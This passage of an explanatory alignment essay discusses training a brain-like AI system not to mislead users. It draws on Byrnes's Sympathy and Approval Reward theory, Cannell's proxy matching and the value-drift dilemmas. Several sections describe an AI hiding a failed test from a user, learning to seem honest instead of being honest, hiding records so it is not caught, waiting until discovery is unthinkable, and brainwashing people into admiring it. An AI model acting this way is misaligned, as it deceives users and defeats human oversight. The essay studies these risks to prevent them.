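2. The person asks what the system expected the user to believe after reading the report, and what it hoped to gain. They ask this about every report they review, so the question doesn't reveal the verdict.
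3. The person describes the plan: "You left out the failed test so that the user would think the product was sound."
4. Within a second or two, while the system is considering that description, the person gives the verdict.

The reminder brings the plan back to mind six hours later. It also activates the system's concept of a false belief as it stands at 16:00, which may differ from the morning's version. The current version needs the new value, because the system will use it in future plans.

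One such episode could teach the wrong lesson, since the system is also thinking about being questioned and found out. The person therefore needs matched episodes that separate these from deceit:

| Episode | Meant to mislead | User found out | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system hides a failed test, and the user finds out | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| The system hides a failed test, and the user never finds out | Yes | No | −1 |
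| The system leaves out a failed test by accident, and the user finds out | No | Yes | 0 |
| The system reports every test | No | No | 0 |

The person gives the same kind of reminder each time. We can assign one weight to the intention to mislead, one to the user finding out, and one to everything the four episodes share, such as the questioning and the benefit the system hoped for. The only weights that fit all four labels are −1 for the intention to mislead and 0 for the other two.

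Suppose the system has already learned to fear discovery and has nothing against lying. With a learning rate of 0.1, and each round containing all four episodes in the order shown, the delta rule changes its weights as follows:

| Rounds | Intention to mislead | User finding out | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| 20 | −0.89 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
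| 40 | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The fourth episode is important because it has the same questioning without a penalty. If the person asked questions only after a lie, the system might learn to avoid remembering its reasons or admitting them. For the same reason, the verdict should depend on the plan, not on how willingly the system describes it.

The second episode is the hardest to arrange. The person has to know about a lie that the user never discovers, perhaps by planting the failed test and watching what the system does. But once the person gives the verdict, the system learns that someone has caught it. So no episode with a spoken verdict can separate lying from being caught by the person who gives the verdict. A silent reward signal would help only until the system learned what the signal meant.

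The reminder might also fail to bring back the original plan. The system could instead imagine the plan the person describes, or think about the accusation and how to answer it. A detector could check whether the intended thought was active, but then people would again need to know something about the system's insides. Without a detector, they would have to judge the lesson by its effects, for example by giving the system new opportunities to mislead a user when it has good reason to think nobody will ever check.

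## Human approval: how people learn from being judged

A person who got into trouble for lying yesterday may, when tempted to lie again today, picture the other person's face, feel ashamed before saying anything, and drop the idea without being reminded. If a brain-like learner could do the same, it would judge its own plan while it was still planning, and no one would have to link a later human label back to what it was thinking at 10:00.

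In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed an explanation of how brains do this. He developed it the next year in two posts, beginning with *Social drives 1* (2025). In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers what would happen if programmers built similar drives into an AGI.

### Reading another person's feelings

When someone learns that a colleague thinks well of them, the news feels good, although the steering part of the brain has no concept of a colleague or a compliment. Byrnes thinks the brain makes the connection in four steps:

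1. The brainstem has crude innate detectors for other people. They respond to faces, voices and a human way of walking, and they turn on a signal in the steering part that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. Thought assessors learn to predict this signal from the world-model. After that, remembering or imagining a person can also turn it on, just as hearing about a spider behind you can make you nervous before you see it.
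3. The steering part influences attention and the rate of learning. When a spider appears, attention jumps to it, so the assessors learn about the spider and not about whatever you were daydreaming of.
4. Some assessors learn to recognise your own feelings, such as displeasure, and they learn only while you are attending to your own body. When the "person" signal comes on, that attention lapses for a fraction of a second. The concepts of feelings in your world-model then settle on whatever fits the other person, and the assessors report that person's apparent feelings to the steering part.

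Byrnes gives the example of a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One assessor uses what the learner sees, and it learns to predict the learner's stress when Zoe arrives. A second uses the learner's concepts of feelings, and it signals stress only when Zoe herself seems stressed. The steering part can therefore distinguish the learner's stress from Zoe's. Nobody has to label the concept of displeasure, because the learner's own displeasure has already trained the assessor.

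On this account, innate social reactions can depend only on what other people seem to feel. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering part can't use that information, because it has no concept of a saxophone. It has no concept of a false belief either, so a brain-like learner with these drives would have no innate reaction to the idea that the user will believe something false, though it could react to how someone would feel about it.

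### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Two further signals turn the reading into a reward. One records whether the learner regards the other person as a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief rise in arousal that reflects how important the encounter feels. Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams, but a simple formula captures most of it:

r = g × a × f × p

Here g is 1 when the "person" signal is on and 0 when it is off, and a is the importance of the encounter. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, with negative values for displeasure.

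Byrnes then asks when this circuit is most active. Eye contact sets it off strongly, and so does someone turning to face you or saying "hey". At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. So a learner that often gets its rewards this way comes to want people to be pleased with it in particular, and the brain needs no separate circuit for wanting admiration. Byrnes gives the four combinations their own names:

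| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

He would probably leave the second row out of an AGI by keeping f positive. This could be essential for training with labels. Suppose a supervisor's displeasure is −5 and the encounter has an importance of 0.8. If f is 1, the reward is −4. If the system has come to see the supervisor as an enemy and f is −1, the reward is +4, so each scolding reinforces the behaviour she wants to stop.

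Sympathy Reward might not discourage the misleading report at all, because the user is happier believing that the product is sound. Byrnes expects that a very powerful system guided only by Sympathy Reward would maximise pleasant feelings, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward counteracts this by encouraging the system to respect people's preferences and follow norms. Byrnes argues that some strength of Sympathy Reward must have an effect without overwhelming every other motive, but he doesn't know what that strength is.

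Approval Reward is also relevant to the first-person problem, because the other person's displeasure is about the learner's own conduct. Byrnes thinks an AGI could acquire Sympathy Reward by watching videos, but would need live people to talk to it and judge it to acquire Approval Reward.

### From a scolding to the next day's plan

Suppose that at 16:00 the supervisor tells the system, with obvious displeasure, that its report was dishonest. Her face and voice turn on the "person" signal, the assessors register her displeasure, and the system receives a reward of −4. The 10:00 plan is no longer active, so it may get none of the blame, but the world-model learns by ordinary prediction that misleading a user makes her angry.

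At 10:00 the next day, the system considers leaving out another failed test. Its world-model predicts her reaction. The thought of her turns on the "person" signal, and the assessors indicate displeasure again. If the imagined displeasure is half as strong as the real displeasure was, the reward is −2. The reward arrives while the plan is still active and lowers the plan's valence.

The night between the scolding and the new plan makes no difference as long as the system remembers what it learned. In Byrnes's example of a similar delay, someone important says something confusing to you, and an hour later you realise it was praise. The pleasure comes at that moment, triggered only by a thought.

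An imagined judge has lasting influence only if the imagined reaction produces a real reward signal. Suppose the thought of the supervisor's displeasure had only a learned value of −1, and the system often imagined her displeasure without any penalty following. With a learning rate of 0.1, the delta rule would shrink the value by a tenth each time, leaving about −0.12 after 20 occasions. In Byrnes's account, the assessors come before the reward signal in the chain, so imagining her displeasure produces a fresh penalty of −1. That penalty matches the prediction, so the value doesn't change. The assessors also learn little or nothing during imagination, so repeatedly imagining a reaction doesn't weaken their response.

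This deals with the timing, but the structural problem now lies in how the world-model explains the supervisor's anger. If the system concludes that she was angry because the test records reached her, it can imagine a scene in which it hides them better and she is content.

### Evidence and a rival account

Byrnes is less confident about each successive step. He is most certain of the innate detectors and the assessors, and fairly comfortable with the account of how people read one another's feelings. He calls the particular drives speculative and, at best, oversimplified. The combination of ideas is his own, but in a preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he writes that the individual ideas have support in neuroscience, including visual detectors in the brainstem and supervised learning in the amygdala.

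He doesn't know which cells carry the "person" signal, but he guesses they are in the hypothalamus. Researchers could look for them by locating the innate face detector and then studying each place it connects to.

Some of Byrnes's behavioural evidence comes from rats. In a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In 2014, Bartal and colleagues reported that rats free a trapped companion, but only when they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes concedes that neither result requires his circuit, because a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

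The rest of the evidence is mostly everyday experience. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. That fits a circuit in which important people count for more, but it also fits many other theories. Byrnes used to think that people want approval from those they admire, and now thinks they want it from anyone who feels important to them. In June 2026 he added a note to an older essay, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, telling readers that very little of it was still worth reading.

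An experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College offers some indirect support. Researchers linked another person's joy to rewards for the participants, who came to care more about that person, even after the rewards stopped. Byrnes suggests that a person who keeps appearing alongside good things shifts towards "friend" in the learner's brain, which would explain the result. But the experiment didn't test for the circuit, and ordinary conditioning might also explain the result.

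Beren Millidge, another writer on brains and AI, has a simpler theory. In a 2023 essay he argued that empathy follows from the way brains learn to predict reward, so it didn't have to evolve for its social benefits. On this view, a response learned from one's own pain would extend to the sight of someone else in pain, because the two are similar. Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that resemble each other, such as tofu and feta.

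If Millidge is right, a brain-like AGI might acquire some empathy without any special code. But in Byrnes's view, it would soon learn that another person's pain does not harm it, unless programmers wrote a reward that made that pain bad for it too.

### How a crude detector finds a learned concept

Cannell, who proposed transplanting circuits from one agent to another, describes the first part of this process more generally as "correlation-guided proxy matching". An old part of the brain contains a simple innate detector, and a newer part learns a much better concept of the same thing. The two tend to be active at the same time, so the old circuit can use the correlation to find the learned concept and connect to it.

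Cannell's example is sexual attraction, which he thinks starts from simple detectors for a human shape and for symmetry. The innate human face detector may be just as simple, since there is some evidence that it responds to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

A crude detector can pass on its mistakes to the assessor it trains. Suppose the face detector responds in 60 per cent of the moments when a person is present, and also whenever the learner sees a three-pin wall socket. An assessor trained on it by the delta rule would learn a weight of about 0.6 for people and 1 for sockets. Detectors for voices and movement help correct this, because sockets don't trigger them.

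Byrnes thinks proxy matching is very much on the right track, apart from some details. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he disagrees with Cannell about how much evolution had to specify. Byrnes thinks people have many separate innate drives, including one for social status. Cannell thinks children learn to seek status the same way they learn to control their limbs, because other people's opinions have a large effect on their lives. Cannell did accept that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, which narrows the gap between them.

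Why an AGI wanted human approval would matter a great deal. If it wanted approval only because people controlled its surroundings, it would have no reason to want it once they lost that control.

Proxy matching wouldn't work directly for "dishonest", because deception has no simple sensory cue like the three dark blobs. A lie and an honest mistake can look and sound identical. Human approval avoids this problem by using detectors for a person and their displeasure, which are easier to recognise, while the world-model infers what the person is displeased about.

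### Two routes to taking pride in honesty

Approval Reward can continue after any particular audience is gone, because people come to imagine how others would see them and to take pride in certain traits. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes describes two ways this happens, using the example of a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think highly of wine connoisseurs. He notices that they like him better when he talks about wine, and soon he enjoys imagining their approval when they aren't there. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts by loving the taste of wine. Meeting another enthusiast excites him, the excitement turns into admiration, and he becomes proud to be the kind of person he admires.

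Training with labels resembles the person-first route. A supervisor called Hugh approves of honest work, and the system learns to be honest because it wants his approval. Byrnes doubts this would work, because programmers could choose whose approval the system wants but not how it learns to get it. Some of the actions Hugh approves of will be honest and others will only seem so, but all of them will end with his approval. Byrnes also expects the system to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the impression it makes is what helps it predict Hugh's immediate reaction.

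Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. A system that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire clear and truthful people, and then take pride in being honest with others. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, and admits that the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar.

The weak point is the step from understanding something to telling the truth about it. Any system with goals has reason to avoid confusion, and a good liar needs a clear view of the facts. Byrnes suggests that a kind of cross-talk between thoughts leads people to want to share what they enjoy. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people have the same tastes, which would have been a problem because a clever AGI would correct the mistake. He now leans away from that explanation but remains quite uncertain about the mechanism.

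In his notes, he writes that a pessimist would find it terrifying to depend on such a convoluted plan, while an optimist would be encouraged that studying humans produced an idea nobody would otherwise have had, and would hope that a simpler version exists. This approach would rely much less on the human label "dishonest" and more on the innate dislike of confusion.

### Whether honesty depends on the chance of getting caught

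The same pessimist and optimist argue about what happens when nobody can catch the system. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that this happens only because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligent system could make plans in which getting caught was unthinkable, and then nothing would hold it back. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

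The optimist replies that people also want to look good to judges who can't catch them. They may care how they would appear to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, which nobody tries to brainwash. The optimist adds that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is confident that he is right. So he seems to be protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct, rather than trying to avoid anger.

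The pessimist doubts that such pride can last without real people to support it, because isolation and unchecked power both destabilize people. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Perhaps programmers could also change whatever makes humans need regular contact with real people who judge them.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right sort of setup. The evidence is thin, mostly one man's introspection and the example of a politician who, as the optimist concedes, never had absolute power.

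Still, the argument implies that a system would need to imagine a judge who knows everything the system knows. Such a judge would disapprove of the misleading plan even if nobody ever checked the test records. If the imagined judge knew only what the real supervisor could find out, the system wouldn't imagine any displeasure at a well-hidden lie. Fear of discovery isn't a substitute because, as the optimist says, a ruthless AGI that feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

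### Who counts as a person

This works only if the system reacts to people as people. Byrnes warns that it might feel nothing for humans, as most humans feel nothing for bacteria, or that it might care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on them that humans need. In clear cases, innate detectors determine the reaction. People differ about flies and bees, and someone's reaction can change after they read a blog post or find that their friends have started to care.

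Programmers could give an AGI ready-made classifiers for human faces and speech, and use video classifiers to choose whose approval it wants. They would also need to connect the system's concepts of human emotions to the reward code. One option is to give the system emotions like ours and let it learn from them, as in the four steps. Byrnes leans towards another, in which the system watches a lot of video and researchers find and label the emotion concepts inside it. Researchers would then have to search an unlabelled world-model again, this time for displeasure instead of deception.

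The system would also have a motive to make mistakes. Sympathy Reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant, which gives people a reason to look away, or to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or doing fine. A scolded system could protect itself in similar ways, most simply by not thinking about the supervisor while it planned, so the imagined judge would be missing at 10:00, when the system needed it.

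Byrnes wonders why people pay attention to a suffering friend when they could easily look away. He thinks anxiety holds their attention, and that they like to see themselves as compassionate. He also mentions love and an innate interest in other people. An AGI without these might find it easier to look away.

### Whether real verdicts should go on correcting the system

Programmers have to decide whether the assessors behind an imagined judge should keep learning, just as they must for the assessors trained on videos. Byrnes describes two related dilemmas. The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" concerns thought assessors trained on ground-truth labels such as "honest" and "dishonest", while the "value drift dilemma" concerns the learner's values more generally.

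| Dilemma | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral reaction updating | Keep updating from new labels. Eventually something such as a new technology creates situations in which the labels no longer match what people intended. | Update for a while, then stop. Eventually the world and the system's understanding of it change so much that the earlier updates no longer mean what they did. |
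| Value drift | Don't lock in certain current values, such as "torture is bad". Nobody can then reason about what the system will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. | Lock them in. This prevents future moral growth, and it makes the system fragile and brittle when technology and understanding change radically. |

In the first dilemma, continuing to update the assessor risks Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once something optimises for it. Suppose the system's assessor gives misleading a user a value of −1, and a supervisor who can no longer follow the work labels misleading reports +1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value becomes positive after the seventh such report. Freezing the assessor would protect it from these labels, but not from changes in the system's concepts.

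Byrnes says he kept rejecting one approach because of the first dilemma, switching to another, and rejecting that because of the second. He now regards both as facts of life that human societies would face even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he leans towards the first option in each, letting real verdicts keep correcting the system and leaving its values open to change, because humans already live this way.

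He has two hopes for limiting the damage. The first is that an AGI that mainly works out the truth and discusses it with people could start on these problems before it had transformed the world, although hard thinking about philosophy might change its concepts even without new technology. The second is that the AGI might use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. But foresight would also preserve a wish to seem honest, if the AGI had learned that by then.

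The pessimist traces the need for real judges to the first dilemma. The reactions that support an imagined judge gradually lose their meaning unless people keep giving fresh verdicts. Even then, the imagined judge is only as good as the people who give the verdicts, and a system that controls what those people can see also influences what they teach it.
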